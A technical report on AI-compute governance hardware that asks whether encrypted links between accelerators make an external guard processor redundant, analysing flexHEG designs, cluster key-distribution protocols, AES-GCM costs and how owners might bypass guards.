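# Whether Encrypted Links Make an External Guard Processor Redundant on AI Accelerators

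## The question and the hardware it concerns

An AI accelerator is a chip specialised for AI computation, together with its memory. Nvidia's graphics processing units (GPUs) are the most common kind; Google's tensor processing units (TPUs) are another. Training a leading model takes thousands of accelerators working together for weeks, and only a handful of companies can design and make them. People who work on AI governance therefore often look to apply rules through the chips, such as a ceiling on the computation that goes into one model, or a requirement to prove that a model passed a safety test. Some proposals would add a guard processor, which is a second, smaller processor that checks or enforces rules on how the owner uses the accelerator.

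The guard might be a separate chip outside the accelerator's package (an external guard) or part of the accelerator itself (a built-in guard). The obvious attack on an external guard is to run a wire around it, which the owner can try because the hardware is in their own building. One defence is to make the accelerator work only over encrypted links, with the guard supplying the keys. The accelerator must then reject any link that lacks the right encryption, so it already enforces one rule that its owner might want to break. The question is why it should not enforce the remaining rules as well, and what the external guard would still be for.

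### From the die to the data centre

A die is a single piece of silicon. The package is the sealed unit around it, and may hold several dies along with stacks of high-bandwidth memory, where the accelerator keeps a model's weights and intermediate results. Server makers mount packages on a printed circuit board, which supplies power and carries signals to the other components. Boards go into trays, and trays into racks. Tampering gets easier with each step outward from the die. Unplugging a cable between two racks takes no special equipment, but Petrie and Aarne (2025), in *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, expect that an attacker would need something like a focused ion beam machine to alter logic on the chip itself.

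Data leaves an accelerator by three main routes. The host link, which on many servers is a standard connection called PCIe, joins the accelerator to the server's central processor (the host CPU). The host CPU loads programs and data onto the accelerator and controls what it runs. The accelerator-to-accelerator link, such as Nvidia's NVLink, is much faster and lets neighbouring chips share work. A network card, or network interface controller, carries traffic over the data-centre network to accelerators in other racks.

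The H100, an Nvidia accelerator from 2022, transfers roughly 900 gigabytes per second over NVLink and 128 over PCIe, according to Petrie and Aarne. PCIe also carries the traffic bound for the wider network. The accelerator exchanges data with its own memory at about 3,000 gigabytes per second, but that traffic stays inside the package, while NVLink and PCIe traffic leaves it. In Nvidia's NVL72 rack, 72 accelerators of the later Blackwell generation share one NVLink network. Each compute tray holds four accelerators, two CPUs and several network cards. NVLink connects the accelerators to switches in separate trays, and optical cables connect the network cards to other racks. Even the fastest traffic between accelerators therefore passes through wiring and devices that the data centre's owner can reach.

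These links matter for governance because an observer can learn little about a job from a single accelerator. Meta trained the largest version of its Llama 3 model on 16,000 H100s, and an observer of any one of them would probably have seen only ordinary matrix multiplications. The movement of data between chips reveals the size and shape of the whole job. Petrie and Aarne therefore list secret rewiring among likely attacks, such as using a bridging device to join two clusters that are supposed to be separate.

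### Flexible hardware-enabled guarantees

The best-developed proposal for a guard processor is called flexible hardware-enabled guarantees, or flexHEGs. David Dalrymple, who writes as "davidad" and worked at the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British government research funder, developed the original concept. Its first public outline, the short memo *Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees (flexHEG)* (August 2024), is based on two requirements. The first is that no technically viable method, including sophisticated physical tampering, can bypass the check without permanently disabling the device. The second is that the people who set the rules can change them without new hardware. The memo assigns the rule-checking to a "secure processor", an auxiliary device in a securely assembled chassis. The design also includes inputs that carry information about the accelerator's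 activity to the processor, a tamper-detection system that can disable the chip, and a power source that does not depend on the owner.

*Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2024), an interim report, followed the same month. Its design placed the secure processor between the accelerator and the rest of the world, where it could read, block or encrypt whatever went in or out. A single tamper-proof enclosure would surround the accelerator, its memory and the secure processor. New firmware for the secure processor would need signatures from k of n authorised parties, so that no single government could change the rules. The report also described a parallel effort to build a demonstration prototype from off-the-shelf parts for under $5,000 a unit, most of it for the AI processor. The prototype was not meant to meet the full security requirements.

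ARIA then commissioned a three-part series, published in April 2025, that renamed the secure processor the "guarantee processor". This report uses "guard processor" for both terms. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) gives the overview. The second part, by Petrie and Aarne, covers the engineering, and *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) covers uses in international governance.

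By then the definition had widened, as an appendix to the overview explains. In Dalrymple's original vision, the device would automatically apply a ruleset agreed among many parties, with no software bugs and no weakness to tampering. It would never need to report to any authority, and the ruleset would limit what later rulesets could demand. Petrie and colleagues kept the aims of transparency and updatability, and the principle that a device's basic functions should not depend on "phoning home". They relaxed much of the rest, making fully automatic enforcement one configuration among several. A flexHEG in the wider sense may do nothing except verify claims, with the user choosing to pass the results on or a government compelling the user to do so.

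Their reasons were partly technical and partly political. A chip cannot measure malicious intent. Nobody could justify treating the tamper protection as flawless before the technology was widely used, so early versions would probably need physical inspections, and inspectors would need a register of who owns the devices and where they are. States might see a binding international ruleset as an infringement of their sovereignty. Limits on future rules would require a formal language precise enough to define a term like "backdoor", and a bottom layer of firmware that nobody could ever update, so it would have to be correct from the first day.

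None of this settled where to put the guard. The overview recommends developing an open-source circuit design that a manufacturer could use "either as a separate chip or integrated into a larger chip design". *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025), an outside paper, likewise describes flexHEGs as modules either built into the chip or attached to it as a device.

### The guard and its supporting mechanisms

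A guard processor in these designs is a general-purpose processor, so that new rules can arrive as firmware (the low-level code that runs directly on a device). Its designers want it to be small and open source so that suspicious outsiders can check it. The guard can be either inline or key-holding. An inline guard sits in the path of all the accelerator's traffic and can read or block it, so it has to keep up with the link. A key-holding guard supplies the keys for encrypted links, while the data travels by another path.

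The secure enclosure is a physical casing that either shows afterwards that someone has opened it or responds to the intrusion at once. A responsive enclosure might contain a mesh of fine conductors whose electrical properties change when a tool breaks through. It could respond by erasing secret keys and, in stricter versions, by permanently disabling the accelerator, for example by blowing large numbers of microscopic fuses. An enclosure can hold anything from one chip to a rack of servers.

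Secure boot checks firmware at start-up and lets the chip run it only if it carries a valid signature from an approved key. Manufacturers often pair it with rollback protection, which stops an owner from reinstalling an older signed version with a known flaw. Attestation lets a device prove to a remote party what it is and which firmware it is running. The device signs a statement of both with a secret key in protected hardware, and the other party checks the signature before trusting the device with data or keys.

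Commercial accelerators already have some of this machinery, to varying degrees. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026), which sets demanding requirements for AI hardware, calls for a root of trust in the accelerator (a protected component that holds the device's identity and keys), attestation, and encrypted links between accelerators. It also records gaps: memory isolation and code verification on Nvidia's Blackwell chips depend on a protected environment in the host CPU, and commercial vendors' threat models exclude physical attacks, so those vendors do not undertake to protect against an owner who physically tampers with the hardware.

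### The redundancy argument

The case against a separate guard chip has five steps. As in security engineering, a "trusted" part here is one whose failure or malicious behavior would break the guarantee, whether or not anyone has good reason to rely on it.

1. An external guard governs an accelerator only if traffic cannot go round it. Suppose the rule is that no more than a set number of accelerators may work on one computation. The guard can apply that rule only to connections it controls. If the owner adds a second path to the accelerator, chips outside the permitted group can join in.

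2. Link encryption prevents this only if the accelerator refuses plaintext, that is, unencrypted data. An accelerator that accepts both encrypted and ordinary connections leaves the owner free to use the ordinary kind, and the guard's control over the keys then counts for nothing. So the accelerator needs a rule of its own: it will not use a link that is unencrypted or wrongly keyed.

3. The accelerator therefore contains an enforcement mechanism that others must trust against its owner. Plaintext refusal happens in the accelerator's own circuits or firmware. The owner possesses the chip and may have a strong motive to switch the refusal off, by loading altered firmware, say, or by extracting a key. Moving the rulebook to another chip has not removed the accelerator from the list of trusted parts.

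4. A chip trusted that far could hold the rules too. Whatever protects plaintext refusal (secure boot, a well-guarded key, control over the link circuits) could also protect a limit on cluster size or a licence check. On this view an accelerator that can resist its owner over one rule can resist its owner over several.

5. The external guard therefore adds only two things. One is updatability, since the rules on a separate chip can change while the accelerator stays as it is. The other is separate auditing, since outsiders could examine a small guard chip without access to the accelerator maker's secrets.

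The argument is aimed at designs that rely on encryption to prevent a bypass. Petrie and Aarne also describe a design that relies on a physical enclosure instead. They call a guard component on the accelerator's main data path an "interlock", and their diagram shows one secure enclosure around both the interlock and the accelerator. The interlock is the only way in or out, and the casing stops the owner from making another. One benefit they see is that the interlock can treat the accelerator as a black box, with less need to understand or trust its internals. A later summary of the proposal by the Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, goes further and says the interlock is meant to allow robust verification "without needing to trust the rest of the hardware stack". Step 3 directly challenges that hope wherever the enclosure is missing or fails and encryption has to prevent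 a bypass instead.

### How near the published work comes

In their 2024 interim report, Petrie and colleagues list several alternatives to their preferred design, including new firmware for existing accelerators, bolt-on devices that monitor power use, and guards on network switches or host CPUs. They also consider putting the secure processor inside the accelerator chip, either as a distinct block or hidden among the other circuits, but they prefer a separate chip. Their first reason is that a separate chip "with unambiguous access to communication channels" is likely to be easier to audit and trust than a processor inside a closed-source accelerator, especially for parties who can see little of the design process or the supply chain. A separate chip would also probably disrupt accelerator design less, and one guard design could serve several kinds of accelerator.

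That list only partly matches step 5. Both include auditing. Reduced disruption and reuse are practical advantages that the redundancy argument leaves out. The interim report doesn't list updatability as a reason for a separate chip because it requires updatability in any complete flexHEG design, wherever the processor sits.

A major potential downside, according to the paper, is that someone who intercepts the supply chain or tampers with the hardware might obtain accelerators that have no secure processor and hence no restrictions. A one-sentence footnote adds that this danger does not arise if the accelerator is "cryptographically paired so that it cannot operate without a particular secure processor".

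Pairing in this sense binds an accelerator to one guard, so that it will not work with another guard or with none. The footnote does not discuss what pairing requires of the accelerator, but something in the accelerator has to recognise the right guard and stop the chip from working without it. This is very close to step 3. Plaintext refusal applies the same idea to links, and both require the accelerator to enforce a rule against its owner.

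The interim report leaves the matter open in its list of future research. One entry is how the secure processor, the encryption hardware and the accelerator should interact, including the pros and cons of combining them in one chip or keeping them separate, and how to "pair" them securely if they are separate. The next is how far to trust the accelerator. The redundancy argument uses an answer to the second question to settle the first, whereas Petrie and colleagues list both without doing so.

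In *flexHEG*, a talk on the proposal, Dalrymple (Davidad) said that the processor that runs the compliance mechanism "doesn't need to be on a separate die". The original design kept it separate because the team expected to demonstrate the design with an existing Nvidia processor, which they could not redesign. In a future accelerator, he would put it on the same die as an isolated domain, much as Intel builds its Management Engine, a small separate processor, into its own chips. That removes one historical reason for an external guard, but his argument does not rest on encrypted links. He discusses encryption later in the talk, as a way for guards in a cluster to connect to one another and check what the cluster as a whole is doing.

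Other work has moved controls onto the die for physical security. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (Petrie, 2025), for example, proposes thousands of small licence-checking circuits spread through each accelerator. No published statement of the complete redundancy argument has been found. Its five steps combine points that these authors made separately and for other purposes.

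## How an external processor supplies the link keys

Two accelerators can exchange data over an encrypted link only if both have the right keys. A guard that supplies the keys can control which accelerators work together, even if it never handles the data. The arrangement has four parts: a pairing between guard and accelerator, a fresh key for each job, safe delivery of that key to the encryption circuit, and the encrypted traffic.

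### Pairing and session keys

Link encryption combines two kinds of cryptography. Symmetric encryption uses one secret key to scramble and unscramble data. It is fast enough for bulk traffic, but both ends need the key. Public-key cryptography gives each device a private key, which it never reveals, and a matching public key, which anyone can use to encrypt a message that only the private key can decrypt. The device can also sign a message with its private key, and anyone can check the signature with the public key. Public-key operations are slow, so devices generally use them only to pass each other a symmetric key. A session key is a symmetric key that devices use for one job and then discard.

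The guard and the accelerator must first be paired. Petrie and colleagues give no procedure for this, but standard methods suggest one. During assembly, the manufacturer writes the guard's public key into permanent memory on the accelerator. At each start-up, the accelerator sends the guard a random number, the guard signs it, and the accelerator checks the signature against the stored key. An impostor can't produce the signature without the guard's private key, and replaying an old signature fails because the number is new each time. The two chips then set up an encrypted channel. The accelerator must itself keep its other links switched off until that channel is in place.

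### The cluster formation protocol

Petrie and Aarne set out how guards could share session keys across a whole cluster. Their protocol has seven steps:

1. The operator declares which devices will send data to which, identifying each device by a unique ID.
2. Each guard reads the declaration and lists the devices to which it must send data.
3. Each guard obtains the public keys of the devices on its list, either from a central governance system or from a table stored locally.
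4. Each guard generates a random session key and loads it into the encryption engine on its outgoing path.
5. Each guard encrypts its session key with the public key of every approved recipient and sends out the results.
6. The receiving guards decrypt the session keys. They can also check that each sender has approval.
7. The receiving guards load the approved keys into the engines on their incoming paths, which can then decrypt the data.

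In the central version of step 3, each guard asks an outside authority for permission to send to its list of recipients, and can also ask for a bandwidth or time limit. The authority replies with a certificate of approval and the public keys. It gets a report of every cluster before work starts, which Petrie and Aarne think could be useful for international coordination. The central version could also reduce slow public-key work in very large clusters. However, no cluster can form without the authority's cooperation, which is hard to reconcile with the principle against "phoning home".

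In the decentralised version, the guard looks up the keys in its own table without contacting anyone else. The accelerator's manufacturer would normally provide the table, much as Nvidia already does for customers who check attestations on machines without a network connection. Where several governments need to trust the table, Petrie and Aarne suggest that every party monitoring the manufacture of the devices should publish its own copy, so that outsiders can compare them and spot false entries. If someone added a public key whose private half was stored on an ordinary computer, the guards would send session keys to that computer as if it were another guard.

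The protocol distributes keys, but the guards' firmware has to enforce any limit on the cluster. To cap cluster size, Petrie and colleagues would have the devices confirm with one another that they agree on the cluster's members, and check that the group's total computing speed is below a threshold. Without the first check, an operator could declare a different small cluster to each guard and join the clusters afterwards.

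Petrie and Aarne wrote step 4 for a guard with its own encryption engine. If the engine is inside the accelerator instead, the guard has to send the session key to the accelerator over wiring that the owner may be able to probe, so it would have to use the private channel that pairing created. Petrie and Aarne do not describe this delivery, but they do consider having the accelerator's own programs encrypt data, and note that safe transport of the keys "would need to be solved".

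Some network switches also do arithmetic on the data passing through them, for instance adding up results from many accelerators so that each one receives only the total. A switch cannot usefully add data that it cannot decrypt. Petrie and Aarne would therefore make such switches full members of the cluster, with the keys to decrypt the data and encrypt the result, which adds each switch to the parts that must be trusted.

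### AES-GCM

The protocol encrypts traffic with AES-GCM. AES is a widely used symmetric cipher that uses a key to turn any 16-byte block into another block that looks random to anyone without the key. Galois/Counter Mode (GCM) applies AES to longer messages. The US specification, *Recommendation for Block Cipher Modes of Operation* (Dworkin, 2007), defines GCM as an algorithm for "authenticated encryption with associated data". GCM keeps a message secret and lets the receiver detect any change to the message or to accompanying data that has to stay readable, such as the address on a packet.

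For each message the sender chooses a nonce, a number that it must use only once with a given key. It joins the nonce to a counter and runs AES on the result, with a new counter value for each block. The outputs form a keystream, which the sender combines with the data by the XOR operation (written ⊕), flipping each bit of the data wherever the keystream has a 1:

C = P ⊕ S

Here P is the plaintext, S is the keystream and C is the ciphertext that travels over the link. The receiver generates the same keystream from the same key and nonce, then XORs it with the ciphertext to recover the plaintext.

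The sender also computes a short authentication tag. It treats the blocks of ciphertext as the coefficients of a polynomial, evaluates the polynomial at a secret value H derived from the key, and masks the result with one more AES output. The receiver repeats the calculation and discards the message if the tags differ.

This design suits fast links because the keystream does not depend on the data. An engine can compute the keystream in advance and then only has to XOR it with the data when the data arrives. Petrie and Aarne expect specialised hardware that works this way to add almost no delay, with the tag following separately.

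The weak point is the nonce. If a sender uses one nonce for two messages under the same key, both get the same keystream, and anyone who records them can cancel it out:

C₁ ⊕ C₂ = P₁ ⊕ P₂

An eavesdropper who knows one message can then read the other. This is a realistic danger here because the likely eavesdropper is the accelerator's owner, who wrote the software and can predict some of what it sends. Reuse also weakens authentication. The masks on the two tags are identical and also cancel, which leaves an equation whose only unknown is H. Petrie and Aarne warn that reuse could let attackers infer "the secret key". *Pre-Draft Call for Comments* (2025), from the US standards agency NIST, describes the danger more precisely as compromise of the authentication subkey, which is H. The AES key stays secret, but an attacker with H can forge messages.

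Random nonces are not safe for long on links this fast, because two will eventually match. NIST limits a key to 2³² messages, about 4.3 billion, when the nonces are random. A sender transmitting 900 gigabytes per second in packets of 4,096 bytes, each with its own nonce, would reach that limit in about 20 seconds. The obvious alternative is to use a counter. NIST's *Second Pre-Draft Call for Comments* (2026) describes a nonce made of a fixed field, which can identify the device, and an invocation field, which can count messages. The count must never return to zero under the same key. An owner who could cut the power, restart the engine and get the old session key loaded again would cause nonces to repeat under that key, and GCM is not secure when that happens.

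### One key per sender

The protocol gives each sender one session key, which all its recipients share. Petrie and Aarne chose this over a separate key for every pair of devices because AI jobs often send the same data to many accelerators at once. In a group of 72 accelerators that all communicate with one another, one key per sender means 72 keys, and a sender encrypts each broadcast once. A separate key for each direction of each pair would mean 5,112 keys, and the sender would encrypt each broadcast 71 times.

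Using fewer keys makes a break-in at any one device more damaging. A symmetric key both encrypts and decrypts, so any device that can read a sender's messages can also forge them. In the group of 72, each guard holds all 72 keys, and an attacker who extracts them from one guard can read or forge any message sent within the cluster. With a separate key for each pair, the attacker would get 142 of the 5,112 keys, or less than 3%.

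This is a serious weakness for a rule on cluster size. The owner would need to defeat only one guard to get keys for any number of outside chips, and those chips could take part in the job until the session keys changed. Petrie and Aarne suggest that each sender occasionally use its private key to sign a digest of its recent transmissions. Recipients could then detect forgeries by comparing the digest with what they received, since no other device has that private key, although lost packets would complicate the comparison. Signing would not stop the outside chips from reading the traffic.

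### A cable that avoids the guard

Suppose an owner has two accelerators, A and B, each with its own guard. Under the rules, A and B belong to separate clusters and must not work on the same computation. The owner runs a cable from a spare port on A to a spare port on B.

Without encryption, the cable simply works. A sends data, B uses it, and neither guard has any part in the exchange.

Suppose accelerators A and B both encrypt everything they send and accept only correctly encrypted data. A encrypts its output under its session key, which B's guard never received because the guards did not approve the link. B therefore cannot decrypt A's data or verify the tags, so it discards all of it. The restriction no longer depends on how the owner routes the cable.

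For this, the links must authenticate data as well as encrypt it. Suppose the links used AES in counter mode without GCM's authentication tags, and the owner wanted to feed data from an unapproved chip into B over B's approved link with a third accelerator, D. The owner could program D to send only zeros. Counter mode encrypts data by XORing it with a keystream, so the ciphertext leaving D would be the keystream itself. A small device on the cable could XOR the unapproved chip's data into it, and B would decrypt the result as an ordinary message from D. The tags prevent this because the device cannot compute a valid tag for the altered message.

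Finally, suppose the accelerators can encrypt but have a setting that turns encryption off. The owner controls the host CPU and its software, so they can switch the spare ports to plaintext, and the first cable works again. The cable also works if the accelerators accept keys from anyone, since the owner can invent a key and load it into both chips. Each accelerator must therefore refuse plaintext and accept keys only from its paired guard.

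The same goes for every other port. A could pass its results over PCIe to the host CPU, which could hand them to B. Nobody can close that route entirely, because the owner has to load training data and collect finished models. Petrie and colleagues' maximum-cluster-size rule would instead limit traffic outside the approved cluster to a very low rate, possibly averaged over several days. It could allow a higher rate for backups that only the same cluster can decrypt. Enforcing these limits requires a component that measures the traffic.

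### Reading the traffic and holding the keys

An inline guard can do the measuring itself, because the traffic passes through it. It can also inspect the contents, which Petrie and Aarne use in a scheme to limit the total computation behind a model. Each guard keeps a log of how many arithmetic operations have been performed by its own accelerator and by every accelerator whose work has reached it. It attaches the log to all outgoing data. The receiving guard adds any new accelerators to its own log and keeps the highest count for each. Separate entries prevent double counting when data goes back and forth, and the log for a million accelerators would take up only about 30 megabytes. A guard can block the output if the total gets too high.

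Inspecting packets at full speed is practical on slower links. In *RoCE BALBOA*, Heer, Ramhorst and colleagues (2026) built an open-source network card that runs a small neural network on arriving packets to detect executable programs hidden in the data. It detected 97.8% of packets filled entirely with program code and 89.4% of those partly filled with it. The check ran alongside the card's normal processing without slowing it, and the card can drop a suspicious packet before it reaches the computer's memory. The card handles 100 gigabits (12.5 gigabytes) per second, 1/72 of the H100's NVLink rate.

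That gap is part of why an inline guard in the network card is appealing, and Petrie and Aarne consider this option the most promising for outside developers. Current cards already encrypt up to 100 gigabytes per second. But a guard there would control only the traffic between NVL72 racks, not the NVLink traffic among the 72 accelerators inside each rack.

A key-holding guard does much less work. It stores a list of the devices that may communicate, and it can withhold a key or stop issuing new ones when a time limit expires. It has no direct view of the data, so it cannot determine whether an approved link is carrying a large training run or a weather simulation, or how many bytes have crossed it.

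There are two ways to fill that gap. The guard can rely on the accelerator to report what it sends, which makes the accelerator responsible for the evidence as well as the encryption. Or a tap can copy the traffic from the cable, and the guard can decrypt the copy with the keys it already holds. *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* describes a design that uses taps by default to gather evidence and is meant to work without chips that all sides trust. That design also requires guards and inspections to make sure the devices are wired correctly. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster IO* (2026) cites two other off-chip proposals, one for a layer of network taps and one for "digital perimeters" that commit to a record of a cluster's traffic.

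A tap covers only the cable it is attached to, however, so the owner's extra cable is a problem here too. Suppose the rules now allow A and B to work together, but only on certain kinds of job. Both have the right keys, so data sent over the unofficial cable decrypts normally at the other end, and the tap on the official cable records none of it. Link encryption keeps outsiders out, but it doesn't force A and B to send their data where the guard can read it.

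An inline guard can close this route through pairing. Each accelerator would encrypt everything under a key it shares only with its own guard. The guard would decrypt the data, inspect it and encrypt it again before sending it to the other guard. A cable straight from A to B would then be useless, even if A and B had permission to communicate, because they would share no key.

The redundancy argument is therefore stronger against a guard that holds the keys. In that design, the accelerator encrypts the data, checks the tags, rejects plaintext and wrong keys, and probably counts the bytes and describes the job. The external chip generates random numbers, looks up public keys and checks a list, all small tasks that a modest block of circuitry on the accelerator die could do.

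An inline guard takes over more of the work from the accelerator. It reads, counts and blocks traffic itself, so the accelerator has to enforce one simple rule, which is to communicate only with its guard. Without a secure enclosure around both, others still have to trust the accelerator to follow that rule, but this requires less trust than relying on it to apply changing rules and report accurately on its own work.

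### The cost of encryption

Petrie and Aarne estimate the burden by asking how much of an H100's computing power the encryption would take if the chip did it with ordinary arithmetic. The version of AES with a 256-bit key puts the data through 14 rounds of about four operations each, which they round to 50 operations per byte. GCM's authentication takes about half as long again, for a total of 75. An H100 can perform 1.98 × 10¹⁵ simple integer operations per second, so the share is:

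share = (bytes per second × 75) ÷ (1.98 × 10¹⁵)

| Traffic | Rate | Operations per second | Share of an H100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| NVLink | 900 GB/s | 6.75 × 10¹³ | about 3% |
| Accelerator memory | 3,000 GB/s | 2.25 × 10¹⁴ | about 11% |
| PCIe | 128 GB/s | 9.6 × 10¹² | about 0.5% |

The printed calculation for PCIe mistakenly repeats the memory bandwidth of 3,000 GB/s, but its result of 0.5% is correct for 128 GB/s. The memory figure matters only if a design treats the wiring between the die and its memory as open to attack. Petrie and Aarne describe the whole estimate as an order-of-magnitude one, and it concerns a chip from 2022. They roughly guess that a cost increase of 1–2% would be tolerable in typical conditions, and 5% if regulation required it, so 3% for NVLink is noticeable but not prohibitive.

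Dedicated circuits are the more realistic option. Heer and colleagues recently tested an AES engine in the data path of the open network card. The engine kept up with the full 100 gigabits per second and delayed the data by 44 nanoseconds. It used about 5% of the card's programmable logic and an estimated 0.356 watts. The same encryption on a 16-core server processor reached only a small fraction of the link's speed. Seventy-two such engines would match the H100's NVLink rate and draw about 26 watts, just under 4% of the chip's 700 watts. This extrapolation is crude because programmable chips are less efficient than circuits made for one purpose, and the engine runs AES in counter mode without GCM's authentication. It would also need authentication tags to stop an owner from splicing data into a link.

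Measurements on a newer accelerator show that encryption has a larger effect on communication. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) compared four B200 accelerators with NVLink encryption on and off. With encryption on, bandwidth fell by 11–12% when dedicated copying hardware moved the data and by about 18% when the main computing cores did. Throughput for "all-reduce", the operation that combines results from every accelerator, fell from 185 to 156 gigabytes per second, a loss of 16%, although the benchmark lists it as 10%. Small writes from one accelerator to another took about four times as long. This delay is a particular problem for mixture-of-experts models, which send small pieces of work to whichever chip holds the relevant part of the model.

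The effect on a whole job is smaller because accelerators spend much of their time computing. If a training step spends a fifth of its time waiting for all-reduce, the measured throughput loss would make the step about 4% longer.

A key-holding guard adds no further encryption work, because the accelerator's own engines do the encrypting wherever the keys come from. An external inline guard that relies on pairing does add work. When accelerator A sends data to accelerator B, A encrypts it, each of the two guards decrypts and re-encrypts it, and B decrypts it. The data passes through an encryption engine six times instead of twice, and the guards need hardware that can keep up with the link. Putting each guard in an enclosure with its accelerator brings the number back to two, because the link between guard and accelerator no longer needs encryption. For anyone who cannot rely on an enclosure,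 the key-holding design therefore requires less encryption work, and it also leaves the external chip with the least to do.

Petrie and Aarne offer a less demanding protocol for guards that cannot encrypt everything. The sender attaches a tag to every block of data, but only some tags are genuine, and a secret random schedule shared with the receiver determines which. The receiver checks a random selection of the genuine ones. If it checked 1% of all blocks, an owner who altered 500 of them would have less than a 1% chance of escaping notice. The data travels unencrypted, so any chip connected to the link can read it. The method can detect tampering with traffic between approved accelerators, but it cannot stop an unapproved accelerator from using the data they send.

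## What the accelerator must still be trusted to do

Steps 2 and 3 of the redundancy argument, which make the accelerator a trusted part, are correct for designs that depend on encryption but do not apply to designs that seal the guard and the accelerator in one enclosure. Step 4, the claim that a trusted accelerator could also hold the rules, works for simple rules but is much weaker for complicated ones.

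### Functions that stay inside the accelerator

When an external guard supplies the link keys, the accelerator still has to do four things:

1. Refuse plaintext and wrongly keyed data on every link. The refusal has to hold during start-up, after a reset and in any test or repair mode, because the owner chooses when to connect the cable.
2. Protect its keys. The owner must not be able to read the accelerator's private key or session keys, or make it reuse a nonce by cutting the power. The owner must also be unable to replace the stored public key by which the accelerator recognises its guard.
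3. Run only signed firmware, and reject older signed versions that have known flaws. The firmware sets up the links, so an owner who could load their own version could leave the refusal out.
4. Leave no other data path open. An accelerator has more ways in and out than its main links, including a debugging port, a maintenance bus and features that let other devices read its memory directly.

A failure in any one of these can defeat the whole arrangement. If the owner extracts the private key from one accelerator, they can write a program for an ordinary computer that answers the guard as the accelerator would, and use it to collect session keys. The owner could also replace the guard's public key with their own, which requires no secret, and pair the accelerator with a fake guard that approves everything. The accelerator would still refuse all plaintext, but that would not stop the owner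 from bypassing the real guard.

Closing every other data path is hard. Petrie and Aarne note that Nvidia lets third-party devices read an accelerator's high-bandwidth memory directly. They are interested in this as a way for a guard to collect evidence, but an owner could use the same feature to take data out. Nvidia has closed such paths for customers who want secrecy. Nertney and Mandakolathur (2025) explain in *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs* that a confidential mode disables the debugging port and limits the server's maintenance processor to basic information about the chip's health. Petrie and Aarne add that this mode blocks direct memory access by third-party devices, so a guard would need an exception to read the memory.

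### Why the host link needs a key

Rules about large training runs concern clusters, but a guard that controls only the keys for the links between accelerators leaves any work that fits on one chip ungoverned if the PCIe link to the host CPU stays open. The host can then load a program and data, start the accelerator and collect the results without involving the guard.

A single H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory, enough to hold a model with 35 billion parameters, which takes up 70 gigabytes at two bytes per parameter. Ten thousand accelerators can each run their own copy of a finished model for users and hardly communicate, so a very large service could consist entirely of single-chip jobs. A licence expiry date, or a rule about which models may run, would not bind any of these jobs.

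An open host link would weaken the cluster rules too, because an owner could train a model across the slower PCIe links.

The guard therefore must also control the key for the host link. Even then, it controls only whether the accelerator works and for how long, because a host with a session key can send any program the owner chooses.

### With and without an enclosure

A secure enclosure around both the guard and the accelerator can substitute for plaintext refusal. Enclosing only the guard would not help, since the owner could still run a cable to the accelerator. The table compares the four combinations, where "encryption" means encrypted links with keys that only approved devices receive.

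| Arrangement | What stops a cable round the guard | Trusted parts | What the accelerator must enforce |
|---|---|---|---|
| No enclosure, no encryption | Nothing in the hardware | The guard, and whoever inspects the wiring | Nothing, and it accepts the owner's cable |
| Encryption only | The accelerator's refusal of plaintext and wrong keys | The guard, the accelerator, and the source of the public keys | All four functions listed above |
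| Enclosure only | The casing | The inline guard and the enclosure, plus the outside wiring for jobs that span several enclosures | Nothing: the guard can treat it as a black box |
| Enclosure and encryption | The casing, while the guard's encryption protects data outside it | The inline guard with its encryption engine, the enclosure, and the source of the public keys | Nothing: the guard can treat it as a black box |

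The redundancy argument is sound for the arrangement that relies on encryption alone, because the accelerator must be trusted there with or without an external guard.

With an inline guard in a shared enclosure, step 2 does not apply. The accelerator can accept plaintext without checking which device sent it, because only the guard can reach it. It needs no key of its own, because the guard encrypts whatever leaves the casing. The accelerator's other security functions also move to the casing and the guard. The casing encloses the debugging port, and the guard could block firmware that lacks an approved signature before it reaches the accelerator. Petrie and Aarne's hope of treating the accelerator as a black box is therefore reasonable for this design, and step 3 is wrong about it, although the casing must now resist tampering by the owner in the accelerator's place.

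An enclosure without encryption has a narrower use. The guard can measure and block output, but it cannot control who receives it. The owner could send the output to an unapproved chip, or alter it on the way to an approved one. This may be acceptable for a job that stays inside one enclosure. As Petrie and Aarne point out, the size of the enclosure determines where encryption is needed. If the enclosure holds a single chip, the guard has to encrypt everything that leaves the chip. If it holds a whole rack, the accelerators inside can exchange plaintext over NVLink, and only the traffic between racks needs encryption.

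A guard can treat the accelerator as a black box when it counts bytes, limits the size of a cluster or cuts off a link. To establish what the accelerator computed, the guard can inspect the programs going in, but Petrie and Aarne caution that these are informative only if the accelerator can be trusted to execute its instructions. An owner who cannot open the casing has little chance to interfere with this execution, so the remaining doubt is mostly about the manufacturer and the supply chain. The guard could also repeat a sample of the work and compare results. Petrie and Aarne would like it to be powerful enough to double-check one of the 192 computing units on a Blackwell chip.

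### A design that ran into the same problem

Dhar, Sridhara and colleagues at Huawei and ETH Zürich met the bypass problem in a different setting, protecting a cloud customer's data from the cloud provider (*Confidential Computing with Heterogeneous Devices at Cloud-Scale*, 2024). Some newer accelerators can encrypt data and isolate one customer's work from another's, but most older devices cannot. The researchers designed a "security controller", an external chip in each rack that does both for the older devices.

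An attacker with physical access could bypass the controller by connecting the unprotected devices directly to one another. These devices cannot refuse plaintext, so the design puts them in one container with the controller and with small processors that detect tampering through pressure and vibration sensors. All the devices' traffic goes through the controller. Inside the container it travels as plaintext, and the controller lets two devices exchange data only if a table lists them as part of the same job. The controller uses AES-GCM to encrypt whatever leaves the container. Newer accelerators, which can protect themselves, stay outside the container and encrypt their own traffic.

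The design therefore encloses the chips that cannot enforce anything and trusts the chips that can. This is good evidence that an enclosure and enforcement by the chip itself are substitutes, and that a working system can treat an accelerator as a black box.

The system would need changes before it could restrain an owner. When its sensors detect tampering, it resets the hardware, which destroys the customer's data before the attacker can read it. A reset would not stop an owner who wants an unrestricted accelerator, because they could take the accelerator out of the container and use it without the controller. For governance, opening the container has to disable the accelerator or at least leave evidence that inspectors will find.

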